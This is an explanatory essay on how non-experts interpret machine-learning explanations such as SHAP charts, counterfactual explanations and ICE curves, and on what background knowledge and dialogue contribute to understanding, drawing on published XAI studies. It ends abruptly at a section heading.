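# The explainee problem: whether people can interpret machine explanations without background knowledge, and how conversation checks understanding

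## What is the explainee problem?

An explainer gives an explanation to an explainee, and the thing to be explained is the explanandum. The explainee problem is that an accurate explanation can still fail, because what it conveys depends partly on what the explainee already knows and wants to find out. Teachers and doctors have always had to deal with this. Since the 1970s, so have engineers, because they build computer programs that give people advice, and those people want to know the reasons for it.

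Alex has applied for a higher credit card limit. The finance company runs each application through a neural network, a program that has learned from past cases to produce a score between 0 and 100, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. Alex gets 31. The network uses six inputs: the share of available credit he has used, the months since his last credit application, his rate of on-time payments, the months since his last late payment, the share of his loans with debt outstanding, and the number of loans he has held. Alex is an example from *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), a study based on interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. His name is invented, but his record is real. The researchers trained a three-layer network on a public set of home-equity credit records and presented the task as a credit card application because participants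 would find that more familiar. The network was right 73% of the time, so its score could be wrong about Alex. The displays he sees are meant to explain the score, and none of them directly shows whether he would repay his debts.

### Four kinds of machine explanation

A machine explanation is any account of a model's output that a person receives. Alex gets three, all of them charts.

One is a chart of feature importance, which shows how much each input contributed to this one score. Xuan and colleagues produced it with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that starts from a baseline, roughly the average score across applicants, and divides the gap between the baseline and Alex's score among the six inputs:

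score = baseline + c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅ + c₆

If the baseline were 48 (an invented figure), Alex's six contributions would have to add up to −17. A single contribution can be calculated by feeding Alex's details to the network one at a time, with values from other applicants standing in for the details still missing. Each new detail moves the score by an amount that depends on which details went in earlier. SHAP therefore averages that amount over all 720 possible orders of the six inputs, or approximates the average.

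The counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction. It might show that Alex would have reached a score of 50 with a somewhat better payment rate and a few more months since his last late payment. The program that produces the explanation generates random variants of Alex's record, starting close to the original and moving further away, until one gets the required score. It then undoes any unnecessary changes.

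An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the easiest of the three to produce. It plots the score at each step as one of Alex's six inputs moves through its range and the other five stay fixed. There is one curve for each input, so Alex has six.

Xuan and colleagues asked participants four questions about each display. The displays differ in explanatory scope (the set of conclusions each can support), and none provides enough information to answer all four questions.

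| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs had the biggest impact on the 31? | Yes | No | No |
| Did Alex's current value of an input help or hurt? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

The last "yes" in the ICE column holds only if Alex needs just one change. The curves cannot show the joint effect of two changes, because each curve keeps the other inputs at their present values, and in a neural network the effects of two changes need not add up. In their later online study, Xuan and colleagues asked only about a single change, which avoids this problem.

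The fourth common kind of machine explanation is prose written by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Sometimes the language model works from a calculation that another program has done. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) runs SHAP on the predicting model, puts the top three inputs into a prompt, and has OpenAI's GPT-4o turn them into a short text. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) keeps the chart and adds text, because the chart alone often means little to people without a technical background.

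Other written explanations are not based on any such calculation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a description of a student or a worker and asked it to make a prediction, such as whether the student would pass, and give a reason. The reason reads fluently, but nobody derived it from an analysis of how the model reached its prediction. Alex could not easily tell it from a paragraph based on SHAP.

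People tend to find such prose convincing. In earlier work that Marusich and colleagues summarise, general users found the narrative more convincing than the bare output in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactual explanations. The SHAP narratives also improved their understanding of the model's reasoning. But when Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict incomes and school results, the paragraphs made no meaningful difference to accuracy compared with the bare prediction, and people followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, and it got only about 67% to 76% of these cases right. People who follow the prediction would do better with a better model, but their accuracy would be weak evidence that they had understood the reasons.

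### What counts as understanding

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023), a paper on explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), distinguishes two kinds of understanding that an explanation can produce. Comprehension is knowing that something is so, and enabledness is knowing how to do or decide something. Alex comprehends something when he learns that late payments lowered his score. He is enabled when he knows what to do about it. Both kinds range from shallow to deep, and a person can have one without the other. Native speakers of English choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading" without being able to state the rule. A learner may know the rule but still struggle to apply it in conversation.

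Buschmeier and colleagues hold that comprehension and enabledness usually grow together, and that nobody gets very far in enabledness without some comprehension. This is a conceptual argument that no experiment has tested, and their own example of native speakers doesn't fit it well. It seems right for Alex, though. If he learns only to "pay on time", he can act on that, but he won't know what to do next once his payments are perfect and his score is still 45.

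Alex may also think he has understood when he hasn't. Buschmeier and colleagues call the feeling subjective understanding and the actual state objective understanding, and they distinguish the evidence for each. People claim to understand when they nod, say "I see" or give an explanation a high mark for clarity in a survey. They demonstrate understanding when they carry out the task or ask a follow-up question that only makes sense to someone who has followed so far. In the paper's example, dental students may say that they understand a procedure while the way they position themselves to look into the patient's mouth shows the supervisor that they don't. To test Alex, someone could ask him what happens to his score if his number of loans goes up, and let him answer that he can't tell from the chart in front of him. Felt and tested understanding differed in the online study by Xuan and colleagues,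 where help from a chatbot raised people's test results considerably without significantly changing how easy they found the explanation to understand.

Suppose Alex's feature importance chart has a long negative bar beside the number of loans. One reader knows that the bar compares Alex with an average applicant and concludes only that his loan history lowered the score. Another reader takes the bar as a hint about what to change and decides that Alex should take out more loans. Four of the nine interviewees similarly took the bars to show a direction for change. If the bar is negative because Alex has already had too many loans, taking out more would probably lower his score further. Both readers saw the same chart, so how well it explains the score depends on the reader as well as on its content. The content must still be accurate, since a chart with the wrong bars misleads experts too.

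Some work on machine-written prose nevertheless judges explanations by their content. In Explingo, a 2024 system that Marusich and colleagues describe, one language model writes the explanation and another grades it for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. All four are properties of the text, so an explanation could get full marks and still lead Alex to apply for another loan. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) lists the usual ways of evaluating such prose as automatic measures, human-centred methods such as surveys, and grading by a language model. Only the human-centred methods involve a reader, and a survey that asks whether the text was clear measures felt understanding.

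### How researchers came to see the problem

The first programs to explain themselves were expert systems, which applied rules that engineers had written with the help of specialists. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, let its users ask "How?" and "Why?". In reply to "How?" it displayed a proof trace, the chain of deductions that had led to its conclusion. Producing the trace took almost no extra work, since the program already generated it while reasoning.

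Rule traces did not work well as explanations for most users. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, describes traces that followed the structure of the program's rules whether or not this suited the reader, repeated themselves, and gave minute detail to people who wanted an overview. Better editing might have fixed these faults, but it could not have made up for the failure to design the traces around what users already knew or expected. Readers had to know a good deal about the rules to learn anything general from a trace. The traces therefore helped engineers who were debugging the system, but not the typical user, who didn't know the rules.

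An obvious remedy was to give the program a model of its user. BLAH, a system from 1980, recorded what the user was assumed to know and left those items out of its explanations. But people at a keyboard give a program little evidence of what they know, so the model can be wrong. Gilbert gives an example in which a conclusion P follows from four facts, A, B, C and D. The explainer believes that the explainee knows the first three, and so says only "P, because of D". In fact the explainee already knew D but had never heard of A, so the explanation, though true and brief, is useless to them.

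Leaving something out of an explanation does little harm in conversation, because the listener can respond. A guess ("oh yes, because of A") shows the explainer exactly what was missing, and a question ("why P?") shows at least that something was missing. A printed trace allows neither response. Gilbert concluded that the computer and the user should work out an explanation together in dialogue, instead of the computer supplying a finished one on demand.

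Interest in expert systems then faded, along with interest in explanation. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, call the roughly two decades from the early 1990s the "Explainability Winter". Work resumed in the 2010s because neural networks had spread and even their developers often could not say how they worked. The new systems again displayed the model's inner workings and, as Mueller and colleagues complained, took little account of the user's goals and knowledge. The task had also become harder, because a network's numerical weights are further from words than an expert system's rules were. Systems that answer follow-up questions have since become more common, but according to Xuan and colleagues, their designers have mostly tested whether users understand the model and paid less attention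 to whether users misread the explanation itself.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) draws on philosophy and psychology to describe how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened and not another, just as Alex wants to know why he got 31 and not 50. They expect to hear one or two of the many causes. Explainers adapt what they say to what they think the other person believes. Miller cites the psychologist Denis Hilton's observation that "explain" is a three-place verb: someone explains something to someone. A bar chart provides the "something" without establishing who Alex is or how he has interpreted it so far.

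Much research on explainable AI still falls short of this picture in three ways. First, it treats the explainee as passive, as if providing information were enough to produce understanding. Second, it takes a narrow view of the social process. Where explanations adapt to the person at all, they tend to adapt to traits that can be determined beforehand, such as expertise or role. But Alex's understanding and his question both change as he goes along. He may start by asking why he got 31, learn that late payments were to blame, and then want to know how many months must pass before they stop hurting him. Third, the research assesses understanding without distinguishing its forms, so a good result may mean that people comprehend the decision, can act on it, or only feel satisfied.

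Buschmeier and colleagues want both parties to take an active part. The explainer would monitor what the explainee has understood and adjust the explanation to it (scaffolding). To show what happens without this, they imagine a bank customer in much the same position as Alex, whose loan request an automated system turns down. By changing the figures and asking what would have made a difference, the customer learns that several small changes may help more than a single large one, and gets better at predicting the bank's decisions. But this customer already knew how to read a counterfactual explanation and ask useful questions. When a system cannot adapt, the customer is wholly responsible for understanding, and one who lacks that knowledge has nobody to supply it.

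## What must a person already know to make sense of a machine explanation?

### Four kinds of knowledge

To work out what would have changed a refusal, the bank customer needs to know what the words and labels mean, something about lending, how each chart works, and what data the network had. Alex may know some of these things but not others.

Reasons for a prediction are of little use to someone who doesn't know what the system has predicted. For *Semantic coordination in conversational explanations of predictive models*, Berman collected conversations in which one person explained a computer's prediction to another. Participants listened to thirty-second excerpts from ten pieces of music and rated how much they liked them, and a statistical model used the ratings to estimate personality traits such as openness and extraversion. The explainer could see the estimates, descriptions of the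 traits, and charts of how much each musical preference had contributed. The explainee saw none of this and had to ask. In a preliminary analysis of 27 conversations, people often discussed the causes of a prediction, but discussed the meaning of the predicted trait even more often.

One explainee didn't know what to make of the word "agreeableness". The explainer guessed that this person was probably not much concerned with working with others. The explainee replied that they had done so every day for many years, and the explainer then defined the word as cooperation with others and concern with social harmony. The collection is small and covers a single task. Personality psychology also gives everyday words a technical sense, which may have prompted more such questions than a loan decision would. Berman still expects similar findings elsewhere when the explainee is not an expert, and warns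 that defining a label can also mislead people. A system that explains what agreeableness means may lead people to think the model uses the concept, when the model has only learned correlations in its data.

Task knowledge is what a person knows or believes about the subject of the prediction. For example, a doctor checking a scan for prostate cancer knows where the prostate lies and that dark areas can indicate a tumour, so if a program highlights part of the scan, the doctor can judge whether that part could matter.

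Knowing how the explanation method works is separate from knowing the subject it is applied to. The interviewees who read a negative SHAP bar as advice about which way to change an input misunderstood what the bar measures, and a thorough knowledge of lending would not have prevented that.

A system's data include the past cases it learned from and the inputs it receives for a new one. Alex's income is not among the network's six inputs, so a pay rise cannot change his score or any of the charts. People who don't know the past cases may find a sound explanation absurd. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for detecting fake hotel reviews that treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This makes sense once one knows that paid online workers had written the fake reviews about hotels in Chicago. People who invent a hotel stay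 are also less likely to mention details such as a street or a neighbourhood, so naming only the city can suggest that a review is fake.

### Why an explanation of the model is not enough

Chen and colleagues argue that task knowledge is indispensable for one purpose, judging whether a prediction is right. Their argument uses five symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hotel example |
|---|---|---|
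| f | The true answer for every case | Whether each review is fake |
| g | The model, which gives a prediction for every case | The program's label for each review |
| z | The model's error: 1 where g and f differ, 0 where they agree | Whether the label is wrong |
| H | Task knowledge, which they call "human intuitions" | What the reader believes about how people write reviews |
| E | The explanation, computed from g | The highlighted words |

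A person has estimates of f, g and z, and understands each to the extent that the estimate is accurate. This definition of understanding covers what researchers had been measuring, though it may seem narrow. Chen and colleagues collected 32 studies that tested people's understanding quantitatively, and every test measured how well people could predict the truth (f), predict the model (g), or spot the model's mistakes (z).

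The first theorem concerns a person who sees a case but not the prediction. It holds that an explanation computed from g alone can help this person predict what the model will do, because the explanation carries information about g. Without the explanation, the person has only the case and their own ideas. The theorem gives an upper limit, since it assumes that people use the information they receive rationally. It would also count an explanation as a success if it simply revealed the hidden prediction.

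The second theorem concerns a person who sees the prediction as well. It holds that an explanation drawn from g alone cannot now improve their estimate of the truth or of the model's error beyond what the prediction has already done for it. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The explanation depends only on the model and the case. Once those two are fixed, the explanation is fixed too, whatever the true answer may be.
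2. Given the model and the case, then, the explanation has no further connection with the true answer or with the model's error.
3. The model already gives the best prediction it can. Chen and colleagues assume that g contains no unused information that would improve its own output.
4. A person with no task knowledge therefore does best to accept the prediction, with or without the explanation.

In a yes-or-no task, spotting an error is equivalent to knowing the right answer, because a review wrongly labelled "fake" must be genuine. In some tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, people already know the answer and need no explanation to see whether a prediction is wrong. Chen and colleagues call these emulation tasks. In what they call discovery tasks, such as detecting fake reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't know the answer. As a corollary, complementary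 performance is impossible in discovery tasks without some assumption about task knowledge, meaning that a person and an explained model together cannot do better than both the person alone and the model alone.

Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The model labels one text "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports label, and can use that to predict the model's next label. But the alien cannot tell whether the text really is about sports, while a human reader might notice that it describes a court case over the cost of a basketball arena.

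People who know the task can use an explanation to look for a model's errors in two ways. They can judge relevance, meaning whether the model used information that bears on the question, and mechanism, meaning whether it used that information in the right way. For example, if an explanation shows that a program predicted a defendant would reoffend because he had many years of education, someone who believes that education makes reoffending less likely has a reason to doubt the prediction that they would not have had from seeing the prediction alone.

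The belief must also be true of the cases at hand. Chen and colleagues use "Chicago" as an example of a word that readers will recognise as irrelevant to whether a review is fake, but also as an example of a word that was a useful clue. A reader who rejected every prediction based on it would have rejected correct predictions in that collection. The explanation would have helped this reader only if it had led them to work out why the word mattered, and so to learn something new about fake reviews.

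### What task knowledge is worth

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each prediction and may accept or reverse it.

| What the person does | Errors corrected | Correct predictions spoiled | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every prediction | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Reverses 20 at random | 4 (expected) | 16 (expected) | 68 (expected) |
| Reverses the 16 that task knowledge flags | 12 | 4 | 88 |

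Four out of five predictions are right, so a random 20 will include 16 right ones on average. Reversing all 20 loses those 16 correct answers and gains 4. In the last row, the person uses task knowledge to pick out 12 of the 20 errors but also picks 4 of the 80 correct predictions, so reversing them gives a net gain of 8.

The final score is 80, plus the errors corrected, minus the correct predictions reversed. Reversing predictions therefore raises the score only if more than half of them are wrong. This model's overall error rate is 20%, so the person has to find a group of cases in which it is above 50%. If the model got 95 right, the person would have to find such a group when the overall rate was only 5%, so the same task knowledge helps less with a better model. If the person would have doubted 9 of the 12 corrected predictions without the explanation, it helped with only 3.

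### How far the proof reaches

The proof takes as given all of g, the complete rule that turns any possible input into a prediction. Nobody who uses a neural network holds that rule in mind. They see one prediction, and an explanation can add information about the model that the prediction doesn't contain.

An explanation can reveal that a prediction was a close call. Suppose Alex's finance company refuses two applicants, one with a score of 49 and the other with a score of 12, and tells them only that they were unsuccessful. The two notices are identical, but the SHAP contributions differ because, together with the baseline, they add up to the score. If the network makes more mistakes near its cut-off of 50, as one would expect of a reasonably good model, the explanation shows which refusal is more likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues measure understanding of error by how well a person's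 suspicions correlate with the actual errors, and the explanation improves understanding by that measure. The reader needs to know how the score works, but nothing about lending. Defining g as a function that returns only a label obscures this possibility.

Knowing which predictions are close calls does not by itself produce better answers. Suppose 30 of the 100 cases are close and the model gets 18 of them right, along with 62 of the other 70. Reversing all the close calls would give 12 + 62 = 74 right answers, fewer than the original 80. Someone with no other information still has no better guess than the model's. But that person could pass the 30 close cases to a specialist, and if the specialist got 27 right, the total would be 89. The second theorem is therefore too strong as a claim about recognising doubtful predictions, but it holds for a person who must answer alone and knows nothing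 of the subject.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a related result in *Explanations are a Means to an End* but draw a different lesson from it. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees all the features of a case and the prediction, knows how often each combination of these goes with each true answer, and always chooses the action with the best expected result. The explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, so it gives this decision-maker no new information. For the same reason, the prediction is also worthless to a decision-maker who can see everything the model used. But real people do sometimes benefit from predictions, so such a proof does not show that explanations cannot help them. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers an explanation is assuming that the reader falls short of the ideal.

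A person can fall short by getting less out of the features than they contain. For example, a reader may take only a general impression from a long hotel review. If highlighted words are a reliable sign of fakes, using them may take less effort than analysing the whole text, even though the text already contained the same information. But the reader has to know, or find out, how well the highlighting predicts whether a review is fake.

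Their reanalysis of an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews partly fits this account. People's accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points with highlighting based on the model, 8 points with similar reviews as examples, and 7 points with highlighting on random words. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words the researchers highlighted. Unlike the alien, these people could read English, and they were poor at detecting fakes without help, which left them much room to improve. Improving on unaided performance is also easier than achieving complementary performance, which requires beating the model as well.

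The theorems also cover only a single case and a person who learns nothing from it. An alien who saw a thousand explained predictions could learn which words go with sports and then sort new texts without the model, and it would usually be right if the model was. Chen and colleagues discuss repeated cases in an appendix and hold that a person without task knowledge still cannot be more accurate than the model. That seems correct as long as the alien sees only predictions and explanations. If it also saw the true topics, it could learn where the model goes wrong, but it would then have task knowledge.

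An explanation can also draw on more than g. Chen and colleagues recommend building information about f and z into explanations, such as by telling the reader that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. To produce that figure, someone must compare past predictions with the truth, so the second theorem does not apply to it. If told that the model is right only 30% of the time when a certain string of symbols is important, even the alien should reverse those predictions, without knowing what the string means. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a similar idea in a method called ILIV-SHAP, which values information by what it reveals about the truth as well as about the AI's prediction. In an experiment, performance was better with ILIV-SHAP than with an existing explanation method. Its designers have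 not yet tested it in real use, where the person or the AI may have information that the other lacks.

### An experiment with made-up predictions

Chen and colleagues also tested how task knowledge affects how readily people agree with a model. They used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which participants believe they are using a working AI but the researchers have written its output. This let them choose which predictions and explanations each person saw.

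They recruited 242 adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each participant judged whether eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year, with the help of a prediction and an explanation that named the more important of two features. For 136 participants, the features were education and age. The profiles described either people aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or people aged 46 to 49 who had gone no further than middle school. The other 106 participants saw the same profiles with the features renamed "feature A" and "feature B" and their values turned into numbers such as 0.85 and 0.13. Renaming the features was meant to take away participants' task knowledge, much as the alien lacks language.

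The group with renamed features agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, and the group with named features 54.32%. Chen and colleagues conclude that people rely more on a model when they have no basis for judging it. But a breakdown by profile type in the paper's appendix puts the renamed group's average agreement at only about 45%, which would reverse the result. The two figures for the renamed group cannot both be right, so the finding is unreliable until someone resolves the discrepancy.

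The second part of the study concerned 70 participants in the group with named features who believed that income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. Someone with these beliefs would expect the young graduates to earn more than $50,000 and the older people with little schooling to earn less.

| Prediction | Feature named in the explanation | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
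| As these beliefs suggest | Education | 90.71% |
| As these beliefs suggest | Age | 83.57% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.00% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.14% |

Only the top two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because their predictions are the same. Naming age as the reason for a young graduate's high income contradicts both beliefs, and agreement fell by about 7 points (p = 0.017). As Chen and colleagues note, the much larger drop to the bottom two rows could have occurred even if everyone had ignored the explanations, since the predictions clashed with what people expected. The explanation did affect people's judgement, but far less than the prediction did.

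They also acknowledge that the experiments do not directly substantiate the theorems, though they regard the experiments as strong supporting evidence, which seems generous. The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether anyone became better at spotting errors. Everyone saw explanations, so it also cannot show what people without task knowledge would have done with predictions alone. A direct test would give participants unfamiliar features and real predictions, show explanations to only half of the participants, and check whether that half answered more accurately. The experiment does support the more modest claim that people compare an explanation with what they already believe.

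### Explanations that add to what experts know

Most explanations rely on what people already know about the task. A few researchers have tried to extend that knowledge, working with explainees who already knew a great deal. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, took ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, so it could have developed ideas that human players lacked.

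To find such ideas, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line it had also considered. At each step of a line, the network represents the position as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched for the simplest pattern in those numbers that was at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one at every step, and called it a concept. They then used positions where the same pattern distinguished the better line from the worse one as examples of the concept.

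Most of the concepts were useless for teaching. The researchers tested each one on an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, training that version on some of the examples and testing it on others, and removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because patterns from human games could account for them just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or a description of any concept. All four improved:

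| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues offer it only as a proof of concept. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though players at this level already do that routinely.

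In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, drawing an attack from a Black pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour takes an extra move but leaves Black's pawn on h6, where it weakens the king's defences. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. A beginner could replay these moves without seeing what they had in common with the next puzzle. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before studying this concept and two afterwards.

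AlphaZero's choices counted as the right answers throughout, so the results show only that the grandmasters learned to predict the model, as the first theorem allows. They also came closer to the truth about chess only to the extent that AlphaZero's moves were better than their own. It is safe to assume that they were, because programs have outplayed the best humans at chess for decades. The same assumption would be much less safe for a network that is right about loans 73% of the time.

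In one case from mathematics, the truth was easy to establish and the explanation had to come afterwards. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Wherever a quantity called the map's Jacobian determinant is not zero, the map can be undone for nearby points. The conjecture is that a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone everywhere by another polynomial map. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI system Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle.

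A person can also check the counterexample by hand. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, so nobody could tell from the result which point it started from. The calculation doesn't show why such a map exists. More than a thousand terms in the determinant have to cancel out, which the mathematician Terence Tao compares to a "massive miracle" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI supplied no explanation. They explain why the formulas contain certain combinations of variables, but not why those combinations have the numbers in front of them that they do.

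Tao starts by multiplying polynomials. A linear polynomial times a quadratic one gives a cubic, and a typical cubic is the product of three different linear factors. Any of the three could have been the original linear polynomial, so the cubic alone doesn't reveal which pair produced it. But if the linear polynomial and the quadratic have no root in common, a slight change to the pair cannot turn one of the three possibilities into another. Once the scale of the two polynomials is fixed, multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which the conjecture ruled out. The remaining steps are to cut the problem down to three dimensions and show that the resulting set of pairs is ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates. Tao proves this by calculation, and admits to having no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

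The standard way to complete that last step uses algebraic geometry. Tao, whose background is in analysis, another branch of mathematics, replaced it with the kind of estimates analysts use, producing a second explanation of the same fact for readers with that background. Someone with neither background can still put the three points into the formulas and see that the conjecture is false, but must take the reason on trust.

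## Do people read machine explanations correctly, and does training help?

Alex's charts require far less background knowledge than Tao's polynomials. Most people can correctly read which bar is longest or which way a curve slopes. They make mistakes when they want to know something the chart doesn't show. Few notice that the information is missing, and most infer an answer from what the chart does show.

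### Reading more than is there

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured both correct and incorrect interpretations of explanations. They recruited 200 people in Britain online, about four in five of whom knew nothing or almost nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw explanations of a program that predicted a person's risk of disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The program was a logistic regression for half of them, which gives each measurement a weight and adds up the results, and a decision tree for the rest, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Explanations of such simple models can be completely accurate, so inaccurate explanations would not account for any misreadings.

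Everyone saw four explanations, each about a different patient and a different disease. One showed the full model as an equation or a tree diagram. A bar chart of feature importance showed how heavily the model relied on each measurement across all patients, whereas Alex's bars concern a single score. A decision surface showed how the prediction for one patient changed as two measurements varied and the others stayed fixed, like an ICE curve with a second dimension. The counterfactual explanation was a sentence.

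Each explanation came with two statements, which participants had to mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For instance, the bar chart showed whether glucose was the model's most important factor, but not whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show the direction of each factor's effect.

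| Explanation | Correct on the statement it settled | Correct on the statement it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% |
| Full model | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures, derived from the study's regression coefficients, are all below the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers. Participants marked fewer than two of their eight statements as impossible to infer, although this was the right answer for four. By the same rough estimates, they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart.

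The scores in the left-hand column are also less impressive than they look, because a person who never chose "impossible to infer" and guessed at random between true and false would get half of those statements right. Many people may therefore have failed to understand even the information that the counterfactual explanation and the full model did contain.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the ones they over-interpret most. Participants rated the decision surface and the bar chart as the easiest to understand. But each type of explanation had only one statement of each kind, and these differed between types, so some may have been harder. The gap between the two columns is much stronger evidence than the ranking of the rows, because it appeared for all four types.

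Some of the inferences marked as errors may have been true. If a small change in glucose and BMI would have reversed a prediction, both probably matter a good deal to the model. Someone who calls them the two most influential measurements might well be right, and in everyday life a good guess is often enough. The study did not count how many of the guesses were true, but many participants did not treat them as guesses. With feature importance and the full model, those who wrongly drew a conclusion were significantly more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. Participants who read the stated content correctly were about as likely as others to draw conclusions it didn't support.

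### How Alex's charts mislead

Xuan and colleagues' nine interviews show how people reach these conclusions. Each interviewee had two minutes to study a chart, answered the four questions about Alex from that chart alone, and explained each answer aloud. All nine found the information a chart was designed to give, but they rarely pointed out when a question couldn't be answered from the chart.

| Display | What interviewees concluded | How many of the nine |
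|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | The bar shows which way the score would move if the input rose | 4 |
| Feature importance | The bars show what Alex should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual explanation | The inputs it names mattered most to the 31 | 7 |
| Counterfactual explanation | The direction of the change shows whether the current value helped or hurt | 4 |
| ICE curves | The size or steepness of a curve shows how much the input mattered | 9 |
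| ICE curves | The height of the curve at Alex's value shows whether it helped or hurt | 6 |
| ICE curves | The same trends hold for other applicants | 9 |

One interviewee mistook negative contributions for low values, reasoning that three inputs had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Suppose Alex's on-time payment rate and his share of available credit used each have a bar of −6. He pays on time less often than most applicants and uses more of his credit, so paying on time more often would help him, but using more credit would hurt him. The bars are identical because they show only that both values compare badly with other applicants' values. Someone who knows that lenders dislike heavy borrowing would give Alex good advice about both inputs, but would be relying on that knowledge rather than the chart.

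Treating the counterfactual explanation as a list of the main causes is a mistake for a different reason. The program searches for a small change that works, and the biggest cause may be hard to change. Suppose the number of loans lowered Alex's score by 10 points and his payment rate lowered it by 2. The explanation can still name the payment rate if a slight rise in it would lift the score sharply and no small change in the number of loans would do much. It can even name the payment rate if Alex is already gaining points for paying on time more often than average, since he might gain more by improving further.

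One interviewee picked the payment rate as the biggest influence on Alex's score of 31 because its ICE curve was the steepest. A steep curve does indicate one kind of influence, since it shows that the score would change a lot if the payment rate changed. But it doesn't show how far Alex's rate is from the typical one. If Alex pays on time about as often as everyone else, his payment rate explains almost none of the gap between his score and the average.

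The interviewers also asked people to predict a second applicant's score using only Alex's charts. In a neural network, the curve for the same input may be flatter for someone with a different record, or slope the other way. All nine interviewees nevertheless assumed that Alex's trends would apply to the second applicant.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after the "leaky abstractions" of software engineering, where users sometimes can't understand what a program does without knowing about its hidden inner workings. An explanation is leaky when people can't tell what follows from it without knowing something it leaves out. Whether it leaks therefore depends on the question. Alex's bars are adequate for finding out which input counted most against him, but they leak when he asks what to do about it.

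One interviewee saw that Alex's number of loans was at the peak of its ICE curve and concluded that it had helped his score. This reasoning would be sound for a model that adds up the separate effects of its inputs, because if no other number of loans would give a higher score, Alex's number cannot be worse than average. But the effects of inputs in a neural network depend on each other, and SHAP calculates a contribution partly from combinations in which other applicants' details replace Alex's. The number of loans that best suits Alex's own record could therefore still have a negative SHAP bar. A reader can't tell whether the inference is safe without knowing what sort of model produced the curve, and the curve doesn't show that.

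Nine people are too few to establish how common each error is. The questions may also have encouraged the errors, since "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that the chart contains an answer. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the 200 participants in the earlier study could mark a statement as impossible to infer and seldom did when they should have. In the later online experiment with 316 people, those who had only the chart and a short note recognised just 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about feature importance and 16.4% of those about ICE curves.

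### Why more information did not help

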